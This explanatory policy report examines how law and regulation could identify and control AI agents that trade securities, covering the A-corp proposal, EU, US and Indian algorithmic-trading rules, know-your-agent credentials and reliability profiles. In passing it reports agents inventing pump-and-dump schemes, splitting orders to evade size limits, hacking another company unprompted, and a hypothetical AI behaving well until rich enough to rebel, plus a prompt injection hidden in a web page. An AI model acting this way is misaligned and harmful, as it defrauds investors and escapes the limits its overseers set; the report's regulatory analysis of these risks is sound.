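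Thin identity would lead investigators to a human, but Arbel and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The human may be abroad or have no money. More importantly, people use agents so that they don't have to supervise every decision, and even a careful user may have no way of preventing a particular harm. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by David Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed pump-and-dump strategies (pushing up a price in order to sell to the buyers who follow) that nobody had asked for. If a shop employee commits a violent crime, the law punishes the employee as well as, or instead of, the employer, and Arbel and colleagues want the same option for AI.

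A penalty only works if it reaches the right target. Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the problem. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if the twins share all their goals, the law has to treat them as one, or Anna will willingly accept the punishment while Betty carries on. AI agents that are copies of the same model may likewise share a goal or compete with each other, and nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings.

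The law can do more through the owner than this argument implies. A person who is liable for everything an agent does, including what they could not have foreseen, has a reason to choose a safer agent, give it less money, or not use one. Enforcing position limits mostly requires knowing which person is behind the orders, since it matters little whether one agent or fifty placed them.

### The A-corp

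Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company meant to supply both sorts of identity. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would have identifiable human owners but be run by AIs. The founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. This is stricter than the law in many American states, where LLCs need not disclose their owners.

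An A-corp acts only through a secure digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can issue narrower permissions to other AIs. One might be allowed to view settings but not change them, while another could spend up to 100 dollars. If an AI presents a valid permission, the action legally belongs to the A-corp, which cannot later argue that the AI exceeded its authority. This would settle the case of the agent that spends 2,000 dollars on Ford shares instead of 200. Either its permission covered 2,000 dollars and the A-corp must pay, or the permission fails the broker's check and no trade takes place.

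A national registry would make such checks possible by listing each A-corp, its owners, the public keys that match its certificates, and the limits on each permission. An entry could allow an agent to trade one class of asset but not another, up to 10,000 dollars, in a named market and until a set date. The other party could check the registry by computer in milliseconds and would not normally learn the owner's name, just as a shop doesn't need a cardholder's file from the bank. A broker would need more, because it must itself identify the people behind a company.

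Thin identity follows directly from the ownership records, but the route to thick identity is more speculative. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, and under this scheme they would hold both through A-corps. A manager that gave wide powers to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so it would choose its subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. If this argument is right, the surviving A-corps would over time each behave like one agent with consistent goals, and fines would influence them as they do ordinary firms.

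Financial markets may be a hard place for this to work. Bankruptcy removes a badly run A-corp only after it has lost the money, some of which may be other people's. Selection also favours whatever is profitable, including undetected manipulation. The wealth at stake ultimately belongs to the human owner, and the authors concede in a footnote that the owner could take it out as dividends and close the company.

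The A-corp proposal includes a mandate on both sides of a transaction, because too few people would probably adopt A-corps by choice. Accident victims don't choose the AI that harms them, and some agents will lie about who they are. Some businesses prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not check. Under the mandate, AI agents that take economically significant actions would have to register and show their credentials, and businesses that deal with them would have to check those credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and anyone who presented false credentials could face criminal charges. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields, including finance.

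Owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they had put in. Courts could still reach an owner's personal assets if the A-corp had too little capital, if the owner mixed its money with their own, or if it was a front for fraud. An owner who ordered wrongdoing would be liable in any case. Proponents of the A-corp say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

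### Objections to the A-corp

An owner might register thousands of A-corps, one for each agent, so that the number of A-corps would mean little. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital cost money, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But AT&T has nothing to gain from doing so, whereas a trader at a position limit could hold more contracts with each additional company that appears independent. Public ownership records would be a better defence, since a regulator could use them to group A-corps by owner, although owners could still hide behind paid nominees, as they can with ordinary companies.

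LoPucki's worry about lax jurisdictions applies here too. Under the registration proposal, registration would be enforced at points an AI can hardly avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power. This seems workable for trading through brokers, but much less so for trading on a decentralised exchange, which has no staff to check credentials.

Three further objections concern AI more generally, and the paper answers each. One is that it treats software as if it had desires and fears, though a fine cannot frighten a program. The paper replies that its argument depends only on behaviour, because an agent that pursues a goal and adapts to obstacles will also adapt to losing money. Its authors have put a simulation online in which language models change their choices as legal penalties change. This makes the claim plausible for penalties that the model knows about, but it is weaker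 evidence about an agent that expects to escape detection.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it was rich enough to stop, and that the A-corp would have helped it get rich. The reply is that an AI seeking resources would otherwise gather them out of sight, while courts can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's property. A lawful way to prosper also makes rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps would have their own reasons to resist a rogue. Confiscation is the strongest part of this reply, but it depends on where the money is held. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, but if the AI alone holds the key to a crypto wallet, there may be nobody else who can carry out the order.

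The last objection is that successful A-corps could end up controlling much of the economy, leaving humans poorer and less powerful. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits of automation would still go somewhere, perhaps to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and voters could keep A-corps out of critical industries. But both measures work only while people have enough political power to use them, and the objection is that people could lose that power along with their place in the economy.

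## The algorithm: who answers for the orders an agent sends

Knowing who owns an account does not stop a faulty order from leaving it. Regulators address faulty orders through separate rules on algorithmic trading, which they wrote mainly for banks and high-speed trading firms. These rules require somebody to test the software, limit the orders it can send and be able to switch it off. Regulators generally assumed that this would be a financial firm that either runs the software or gives it access to the exchange. The rules are an awkward fit for a retail customer who connects Claude to a brokerage account.

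### What counts as algorithmic trading in Europe

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, known as MiFID II. Article 4(1)(39) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue, confirm them, or process them without setting any parameter.

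On 26 February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* to help national regulators supervise such trading in the same way. ESMA interprets the definition of algorithmic trading very broadly. An order is covered if software sets even one of its parameters, even if a human approves every order before it goes out. ESMA reasons that a trader who presses "approve" has not chosen the price or the quantity. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, warns that this interpretation could catch quite basic automated processing.

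A firm could object that a person who studies and approves each order is intervening to more than a "limited" extent. ESMA's reading gives the directive's wording on human intervention very little effect, and a court might disagree with it.

Suppose a European broker's customer is considering Ford shares. If an agent only tells the customer that Ford looks cheap, that isn't algorithmic trading, because ESMA excludes software that merely informs a trader of an opportunity, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. If the agent fills in an order for 40 shares at no more than $12 each and the customer approves it, the trade counts as algorithmic. It also counts if the agent places the same order without approval.

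There is little difference between advising on an order and drafting one. If the agent recommends 40 shares at 12 dollars and the customer types in those numbers, the trade is probably outside the definition, even though the software chose every term. If the customer dictates the whole order and the agent only passes it on, the agent resembles a simple router, which is also outside the definition. One assistant can advise, draft and pass on orders in a single conversation, so a broker can't classify it once, when the customer connects it, and expect that classification to hold for every order.

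### Testing software that keeps changing

The duties that follow from the definition fall on investment firms and on banks that provide investment services. Most of the detail is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6. A firm must test an algorithm before using it, including under stressed conditions, and retest it after every "material change". ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, new types of asset, a new outside supplier and the retraining of a machine-learning component.

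An AI agent can change in all of these ways without the broker doing anything. The AI company may replace the model behind the assistant, and the customer may rewrite the instructions. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If taken literally, this warning could require a new test whenever a customer edits a sentence. A more workable approach would be to test the agent within fixed limits, such as a list of permitted assets and a maximum order size, and to test again when the model or those limits change. ESMA doesn't discuss this approach.

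A successful test proves less for a language model than for older software, because the model can respond differently to the same instruction. A hundred good trades in a simulation do not guarantee that the next one will be good. The briefing calls for algorithms to be testable and controllable, and for supervisors to be able to trace disorderly trading to a particular strategy. This is harder when the strategy consists of a customer's prompt and the model's interpretation of it at the time.

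The stress test also requires trading systems to have enough capacity for twice the highest traffic volume of the previous six months. If a broker's customers are connecting agents quickly, traffic could exceed that level before the next test.

The firm must assess its own compliance once a year, article by article. The risk management function leads the work and senior management approves the result. ESMA wants national regulators to check how firms take AI into account in this assessment. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of the algorithms, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. For a language model, a firm can produce a log of the instructions, the data the agent looked up and the orders it sent. The log is a good record of what happened, but it does not fully explain why the model chose one share over another.

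The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that trading is not among the "high-risk" uses to which the Act's strict obligations apply, although the list comes up for review every year.

### The five pre-trade controls

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. The RTS 6 chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires these checks for all financial instruments, and ESMA counts five kinds. The errors in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

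| Control | What it blocks | An agent's error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | Offering 120 dollars for a 12-dollar share |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth an unusually large sum | Spending 2 million dollars instead of 200 |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for an unusually large number of shares or contracts | Reading a budget of 500,000 dollars as 500,000 shares |
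| Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations in a given time | Revising an order many times a second |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that repeats more than a set number of times | Not noticing that a purchase went through, and buying again and again |

The throttle disables the strategy until a staff member turns it back on. The other checks only stop or cancel the messages that exceed the limit.

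The firm chooses the thresholds based on how the asset trades and how much risk it accepts. The thresholds are meant to stop errors that could hurt the firm or disturb the market, and those errors may be much larger than the ones that hurt a customer. If an agent buys $2,000 of Ford stock instead of $200, the order will probably pass all five checks, because $2,000 is an ordinary trade. A broker would need a separate limit for each customer to catch the error.

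ESMA divides the controls into hard and soft blocks. A trader can override a hard block only after a review involving risk and compliance staff. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss, though ESMA recommends requiring an active step first, such as re-entering the order. This gives a person time to notice a mistake. An agent could re-enter the order in a fraction of a second, so a soft block is useful only if the warning reaches a human.

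Splitting an order into pieces is another way around a size limit. Traders routinely do this innocently, because a large order can move the price. They call the original the parent order and the pieces child orders. ESMA expects firms to apply the limits to both and to keep a running total, so that faulty software can't go on sending child orders after it has filled the parent.

On 1 August 2012, a faulty router at the American broker Knight Capital failed to track which parent orders it had already filled. For about 45 minutes, it kept sending child orders to fill 212 small retail orders, resulting in more than four million trades and a loss of over 460 million dollars. Each child order looked normal, so only a check on the total could have caught the problem.

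The check on parent orders works when the broker's own software splits the order. If the customer's agent splits it first, the broker receives what look like separate orders, and the parent order exists only in the agent's plan. An agent that runs into a limit of 1,000 shares might well try five orders of 1,000, since these systems are useful partly because they find ways around obstacles. To detect this, the broker would have to add up orders in the same share over a period. Even then, it would be limiting purchases, whereas position limits apply to holdings.

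### Who owes these duties when the agent is the customer's

ESMA's answers depend on who runs the agent and how its orders reach the exchange:

| Arrangement | Who must comply with RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| The broker offers its own agent, built on another company's model | The broker |
| A licensed investment firm runs the agent and a broker executes its orders | Both |
| A client with direct electronic access connects an agent | The firm that provides the access, and the client too if it is an investment firm |
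| A retail customer connects an outside agent through the broker's ordinary connection | Unclear, but the broker if anyone |

In the first case, the broker cannot pass its responsibility to the AI company. The broker must understand and control the software well enough to satisfy a regulator, and must be able to suspend trading without the AI company's consent.

With direct electronic access, a client uses a firm's trading code to send orders straight to an exchange. The firm has to vet the client, apply its own pre-trade controls and keep sole authority over their settings, even if the client has controls of its own. These rules probably don't apply to most retail agents, though they would be a strong safeguard if they did. Another EU regulation counts access as direct only if the client can decide the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. A customer usually has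 no such control when their agent sends a request to a broker, which then passes it on through its own systems.

That leaves the ordinary connection, like the one Scalable Capital opened to outside assistants in August. One view is that nobody owes the RTS 6 duties here, because the customer is not an investment firm and the broker is only handling the customer's order, as it would if they had used the app.

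The other view relies on a passage in which ESMA considers orders that start with an algorithm "operated by another market participant". ESMA treats the firm that executes such orders as trading algorithmically itself. It adds that if only one party is an investment firm, that party is responsible, and gives the example of a software provider from outside the EU with no EU licence. An American AI company fits that example fairly well. But in ESMA's illustration one firm generates the orders and another executes them, and the briefing never mentions agents that belong to retail customers.

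The second view is closer to the wording. It would also oblige a broker to test the model behind every assistant its customers connect, even though the broker did not choose the model and cannot inspect it. ESMA would probably have discussed such a large consequence if it had intended it. The dispute matters less for basic safety checks, because ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to block orders with obviously wrong prices or sizes and to check that customers have the cash. It is still unclear whether anyone has to test the agent, retest it and include it in the annual assessment.

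### The American rules: controls at the gate

The United States relies less on a definition of algorithmic trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, whether the orders come from a person or a program. A broker must reject orders that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. It must also restrict access to people and accounts it has approved. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, firms periodically test these controls and the chief executive certifies them every year.

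The broker has to keep control of the checks itself. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff allow one exception, under which a broker may give control of certain regulatory checks to a client that is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. Neither a retail customer nor an AI company meets these conditions. A spending limit built into the customer's agent may be useful, but it cannot replace the broker's own check.

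This avoids the European puzzle, because it makes no difference whether a human or a model chose the quantity. But the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines market access as access to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders). Many American retail brokers send their customers' orders to wholesale trading firms, which often fill them from their own holdings. A trade that never reaches an exchange or alternative trading system appears to fall outside the definition. The retail broker must still supervise its business under FINRA's general rules, but those don't specify the same checks.

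FINRA also makes brokers register employees and other associated persons who design or significantly modify trading algorithms. The rule works when a firm writes its own software, but the engineers who train a model at an AI company don't work for the broker, and neither does the customer who writes the prompt.

In futures markets, the CFTC once planned to go much further. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have required some automated traders to register, test their systems, and keep their source code available for the agency to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly to the source code requirement because the code contains their strategies. In 2016 the CFTC softened the proposal and limited registration to firms with direct access that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. It withdrew the whole plan in June 2020.

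Three broad principles replaced it in December of that year. They apply to exchanges rather than traders. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls, and must tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. A separate rule requires brokers that belong to a clearing house to set risk limits for each customer and screen orders against those limits.

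An agent's futures orders will therefore go through at least two sets of automatic checks, but nobody has to test the agent before it trades. Regulation AT would hardly have changed this for retail customers, who trade far less than its threshold of 20,000 contracts a day. Its withdrawal matters more for a vendor whose agent trades for many people and might have reached that threshold.

FINRA has said more about AI agents than the other American regulators, but mostly as suggestions. FINRA's *GenAI*, published in December 2025, warns that agents may exceed their authority, take hard-to-trace steps, or lack knowledge of the field. A badly designed reward in training could also lead an agent to pursue results that harm investors. The suggested precautions include storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. In January, FINRA listed six kinds of agent that brokers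 had begun to explore, including "trade execution agents" that analyse the market, devise a strategy and carry it out. It added that the list created no new legal requirements.

Almazora reports that by December 2026, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had told the regulator they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The new oversight report warns that brokers' own agents can compound errors that begin as hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up.

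### India's rules for retail algorithms

In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued rules for retail investors who trade by algorithm. The rules took full effect on 1 April 2026, after two postponements.

The broker is responsible for the algorithms that reach the market through it. An outside company that supplies an algorithm is legally the broker's agent, and the broker must handle customers' complaints about it. The exchange must approve each algorithm, and every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange. Customers can connect only with a key tied to the particular customer and supplier, not through an open API, and the orders must come from an internet address that the broker has approved in advance.

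SEBI also distinguishes algorithms by whether the user can see their logic. A "white box" algorithm follows rules that the user knows and could reproduce. The user cannot see the logic of a "black box" algorithm, so its supplier must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. Any change in the logic requires a new registration.

A language model seems to count as a black box, because the customer can't reproduce how it chooses a trade. If so, an AI company that supplies a trading agent in India would need to register, and each new version of the model might need fresh approval. But SEBI treats algorithms that customers develop for themselves more lightly. These need registration only if they send more than ten orders per second, a threshold set by the exchanges. An agent could send 225,000 orders in a trading day of six and a quarter hours without exceeding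 that rate. Whether anyone has to register an agent could therefore depend on who "developed" it, which is hard to say when the AI company trained the model and the customer wrote a paragraph of instructions.

The Indian approach makes clear who is responsible, but it slows down the software. Registering an algorithm makes sense if it will behave next month as it does today, which is least true of general-purpose agents. Hong Kong is taking a looser approach. Srinivasan (2026) reported in November, in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*, that the city's securities regulator plans guidance on agentic AI based on general principles, with humans remaining accountable.

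### What the labels on an order reveal

Orders carry codes that help investigators trace their source. MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to tell which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one and who initiated it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) sets the standards for these records, which identify the client and the person or algorithm inside the investment firm that made the investment decision or handled the execution.

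The investment decision field covers only decisions made inside the firm, so if a customer's own agent decides to buy Ford, the broker has no algorithm to name there. The execution field may contain a code for the broker's routing software. An investigator could use the record to find the customer, but not to learn whether the agent ran on Claude or ChatGPT. Firms assign the algorithm codes themselves, so two brokers that ran the same model would report it under different codes.

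American futures exchanges label orders by operator. At CME Group, the largest of these exchanges, each order carries an operator ID, which for an automated system belongs to the person or team that runs it. Another field shows whether the order was manual or automated. An investigator can therefore see that software sent an order and whom to contact about it, but not which model the software used.

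American regulators track each order for shares and options, from the broker to its execution, in a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It was designed to give each customer a single code, derived from their taxpayer number, that could link their accounts at different brokers. In February 2025, the SEC exempted brokers from supplying the names, addresses and birth years of most American individuals, so investigators have to ask the broker for a name. The database doesn't record which AI model chose a trade.

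The SEC's large-trader ID comes closest to identifying whoever controls an agent. Anyone who exercises investment discretion over accounts must register and give the ID to their brokers if those accounts together trade at least 2 million shares or 20 million dollars in a day, or 20 million shares or 200 million dollars in a month. The vendor whose agent trades for 400 customers would reach the daily threshold if each account traded 50,000 dollars, even though no customer would come near it alone. But if each account held 1,700 dollars, roughly the average at Robinhood, the agent would have to trade the entire balance about 29 times in a day. Most vendors that serve small retail customers would stay below the threshold.

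A broker often has better information than any of these databases, because the customer has to authorise a particular assistant before it can connect. The broker could attach the assistant's name to each order at little cost, but none of the European or American labels requires this.

### The lawmakers' questions and the SEC's position

In a letter of 23 June, Foster and Sherman asked the SEC 13 questions, several of them about controls (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had approved agentic trading before it began, and whether it had required or recommended caps on funding and order size, approval procedures or transaction logs. They asked whether it had studied agents that act on hallucinated facts, social media rumours, or instructions that somebody has hidden in text the agent reads (prompt injection). They also asked about herding, the risk that similar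 agents make the same trades. Their last question was whether the SEC has enough authority or needs new legislation.

The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal, which it withdrew in June 2025, on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. The proposal might have helped with agents that a broker supplies, which could favour trades that earn the broker money. It would have been less useful for an outside agent, whose developer may be neither a broker nor an adviser.

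Atkins had already argued for relying mostly on existing law. In March, in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, he called the SEC's duty to protect investors "technology neutral" and warned against prescriptive mandates, though he was referring mainly to what public companies must disclose. His speech in May dealt more directly with agents. He compared AI to the telegraph and the ticker tape, which had each seemed to require a new system of safeguards. He accepted that opaque models make decisions harder to understand and that errors could spread quickly through widely used tools. But he said the SEC would not tell firms which models to use, because rules tied to today's technology would become outdated.

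Rule 15c3-5 is good evidence for his view. The SEC wrote it in 2010 without language models in mind, and it applies unchanged to an agent's orders. The history of Regulation AT also suggests that detailed rules for automated traders are hard to write and easy to oppose.

His principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy does not settle who is responsible when the customer connects the agent. Existing rules require someone to check the order but not the agent that sent it.

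To prove market manipulation, American authorities generally have to show that somebody meant to deceive or acted recklessly. An agent told only to make money might place and cancel orders to mislead other traders, and each order could pass every pre-trade control. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could substitute for intent if no person is behind such an offence. The question follows an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without any human telling them to. One possible substitute is a duty to supervise the agent, which a regulator could enforce without proving what anyone intended. Someone would still have to decide whether that duty belongs to the customer, the broker or the AI company.

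The SEC still does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) points out that Atkins's 7 July statement on the agency's plans for the year announced no rule on agentic trading. In October, the SEC said it would examine how financial firms use AI, but Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* says the purpose is to make sure they are protected against hackers.

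## The agent's own identity: what know-your-agent checks would add

Most of the rules covered so far identify the customer or check the order. "Know your agent" (KYA) is a name for proposed checks on the agent in between. A firm that adopted them would try to establish up to four things:

- which agent is acting
- whom it acts for
- what that person has authorised it to do
- how reliably it behaves

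KYC already mostly establishes whom an agent acts for. It is harder to establish what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this problem for shopping agents, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Similarly, a broker may see an agent's order but not what the customer authorised.

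Many of the people promoting KYA work for firms that sell identity technology. Ayers (2026), who runs the identity-verification company Socure, presents KYA in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* as a successor to the KYC rules of the 1970s. This commercial interest is a reason to discount claims of urgency a little, though the problem is real. Birch, in *Know your agent*, calls KYA "much more complicated" than KYC. This is plausible, because an agent's model, instructions and permissions can all change within a week, unlike a customer's date of birth.

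### Two checklists

The most detailed framework comes from Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, which divides KYA into five checks.

| Check | What the firm needs to know | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it | A lasting identifier, a record of the operator |
| Capability | What the agent can technically do | Model version, list of tools, test results |
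| Authority | What the agent may do | The principal's mandate, spending limits, a way to revoke permission |
| Provenance | How a particular action came about | The instruction, the data used, the tools called |
| Recourse | Who can stop, dispute or put right an action | A named human owner, a pause control, a dispute procedure |

Gong's main distinction is between capability and authority. An agent may be able to trade options even though its principal has permitted only shares. Gong leaves responsibility with the human or company behind the agent, and does not want to make the agent a legal person.

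Colin Payne, head of innovation at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), co-authored a paper on agents in payments that raises the possibility of a KYA framework. Carolan lists the framework's five questions: who the agent acts for, what it may do, how that authority is documented, what records exist of its actions, and who is liable. A broker could answer all five without knowing which model the agent runs on or how often it makes mistakes. Gong's capability check comes closer to addressing reliability because it calls for test results, but it sets no standard for passing.

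### One trade under a signed delegation

Most technical proposals for proving an agent's authority rely on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that only the signer holds and a public key that anyone may see. The signer uses the private key to sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed since it was signed.

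Suppose a customer wants an agent to put up to 200 dollars into Ford shares, which trade at about 12 dollars. A simple version would work like this:

1. **The customer signs a delegation.** It names the broker and the agent's public key, permits purchases of Ford shares up to a total of 200 dollars, expires on Friday afternoon, and carries a serial number.
2. **The agent presents it.** The agent decides to buy 16 shares at no more than 12 dollars each, or 192 dollars in all. It signs this order with its own private key and sends the order and the delegation to the broker.
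3. **The broker verifies both.** It checks the customer's signature against the key it has on file and the agent's signature against the key in the delegation. Then it checks that the order is within scope, that the delegation has neither expired nor been cancelled, and that total spending stays under 200 dollars.
4. **The broker logs the order.** It stores the order with the delegation's serial number and sends it through the usual pre-trade controls. Only 8 dollars of the allowance remain, so the agent can't buy another share at this price.
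5. **The customer revokes the delegation.** The broker adds the serial number to a list of cancelled delegations and rejects any later order that relies on it. The customer keeps the 16 shares, because revocation doesn't undo a completed trade.

If the agent tried to spend 2,000 dollars instead of 200, the order would fail at step 3. Ordinary pre-trade controls would probably miss that error. The signed delegation also gives a court better evidence than a chat transcript if the customer and broker later disagree about what the customer allowed.

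The scheme depends on KYC, since the customer's signature means little until the broker has linked the key to a verified person. It also depends on somebody keeping the running total. If the delegation didn't name a broker, the agent could present it to two brokers and spend 192 dollars at each. Both orders would look valid, although the customer had agreed to only 200 dollars in total.

Brokers already do part of what know-your-agent checks would involve. When a customer links an assistant to an account, the broker typically issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant sends with each request. The broker can restrict or cancel the token. But a token normally records what the broker's system allows, which may be far more than the customer asked for. An ordinary token also works for anyone who copies it.

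A self-custodied wallet has no broker to carry out step 3. Some wallets run on a program that can do the checking, and Gong recommends giving agents this kind, with spending caps, time limits, approved counterparties and emergency revocation. The program can enforce a cap even if the agent malfunctions, but it can't check whether a purchase makes sense, and an investigator still wouldn't know who set the limits.

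### What exists and what is still a draft

The delegation in the example could take the form of a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that software can check without anyone calling the issuer. The World Wide Web Consortium has published a finished standard for the format of these credentials and how to check them. It doesn't define what a trading mandate should contain, so others have to agree on that.

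Another option, already available to companies, is the verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI). The ordinary LEI is a 20-character code that many companies already need for trading derivatives, and the vLEI is a signed version that a computer can check. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the LEI system and approves the issuers that give companies their vLEI credentials. A company with a credential can then vouch for the people who act for it.

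GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending this chain to software through "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would let an agent prove its authority and its link to a company. The credentials are still a proposal, with two pilot concepts. They would suit a company such as Harbour that put an agent in charge of its trading, but not an ordinary retail customer, who has no LEI.

Payment cards are further ahead. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed purchases by agents since December 2025, and Mastercard uses "agentic tokens" for them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that these schemes help merchants tell authorised agents from unverified bots. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, is closer to the Ford example. The user either confirms each purchase or approves rules in advance, and the protocol is designed to keep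 a record from that approval through to the payment. All of these were built for shopping, where a refund is a common remedy. A broker normally can't reverse a share purchase just because the customer's agent misunderstood.

Blockchain developers have a draft standard called ERC-8004 for public registries of agents. An agent's entry can include an identifier, the services it offers, feedback from others and claims that somebody has validated its work. Such registries are already running, but Gong cites research that found many entries to be placeholders rather than active agents. A second study found many registrations but little activity. A broker would therefore learn very little from an agent's registration alone.

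The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical standards are mostly voluntary for private firms, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying and authorising them. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July, would give NIST a further task (Fortune, 2026). The bill defines a "custodial user agent" whose authority is documented, limited and revocable, and would generally require such agents to record their actions in real time. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January.

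The industry has not settled on a common standard. The head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents need open standards for proving a human's consent and its limits. Without a common standard, a customer with three brokers might have to sign three kinds of delegation.

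### What a credential does not prove

A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular private key, but not which model wrote the order. A vendor could register an agent built on one model, switch to a cheaper model and keep signing with the same key, and the broker's check would still succeed.

Researchers are working on ways to close this gap. A secure chip can attest to the software it is running, and Gong describes a system, EigenAI, that makes a model's output exactly repeatable so that others can rerun the model and challenge a false claim. Both methods need cooperation from whoever hosts the model, so a broker can't impose them on an assistant that runs on an AI company's own servers.

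An agent can change under the same credential even if its vendor is honest. Gong points out that a model update can change the risk while the wallet's rules stay the same, and a new tool can too. If the model starts taking losses more readily, or treating "a small position" as 5,000 dollars instead of 500, its signatures will look the same. A credential could name the model version and expire whenever the version changed. This would alert the broker to the change, but the broker would still have to find out whether the new version was better or worse.

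An agent can misbehave even when everyone knows whose it is. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These agents were identified as OpenAI's without a credential. A credential might have helped an outsider trace one of them sooner, but it would not have prevented the misbehavior.

A fraudster can also exploit an agent without stealing its identity. As RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary* explains, fooling the AI that a person relies on may be enough. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a web page about a small company, and a trading agent reads the page and buys the company's shares. A KYA check would pass the order because the right customer has authorised the right agent, and the order may also be well within the agent's limits.

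Limits can still reduce the damage. The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) identifies a tension between agents' probabilistic behaviour and authorisation rules that give a fixed answer. Capping a delegation at 200 dollars can stop an agent from spending 2,000, but it doesn't ensure that the agent spends the 200 on something the customer would have wanted. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) calls this an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome, a risk that grows as customers replace single instructions with standing goals.

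### Agent reliability profiles

If an agent's identity is such a poor guide to its conduct, firms need separate evidence of how it behaves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard form for that evidence. Hsu formerly led the agency that supervises America's national banks.

They define reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended limits, so a reliable agent can still lose money. The profile belongs to one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its tools, permissions, settings and accountable owner. A model with read-only access to an account is a different deployment from the same model with permission to place orders.

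For a deployment D, the paper writes the scope of the claim as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). A trading agent's entry might look like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | Hypothetical trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much the agent does without a human | Trades without approval of each order |
| O | Where and under what conditions it works | American shares, during market hours |
| A⁺ | Actions it may take | Buying and selling |
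| A⁻ | Actions it may not take | Withdrawals, options, borrowing |
| C | Controls that contain it | Separate account, order cap, off switch |

The full profile is P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}. To S(D), it adds the evidence (E), minimum standards called floors (F), the conditions under which the claim stays valid (V), and details of the issuer and its signature (I). An agent that fails a critical floor gets no profile, however good its average performance.

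Each claim in the scope can be shown to be false, which makes the profile more useful than a general promise of safety. The claim about permitted actions is false if the agent's login allows withdrawals, even if the agent has never made one. The claim about controls is false if the running system lacks the off switch described in the manual. For an agent that needs human approval, the claim about autonomy is false if the logs show people approving everything by reflex.

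The evidence comes in three grades. For an asserted profile, the firm compiles its own records. A validated profile requires tests in the firm's environment, and a verified profile requires a qualified independent assessor to run those tests. A new model version or an extra tool can void or narrow a profile, and the firm may then need to repeat some tests.

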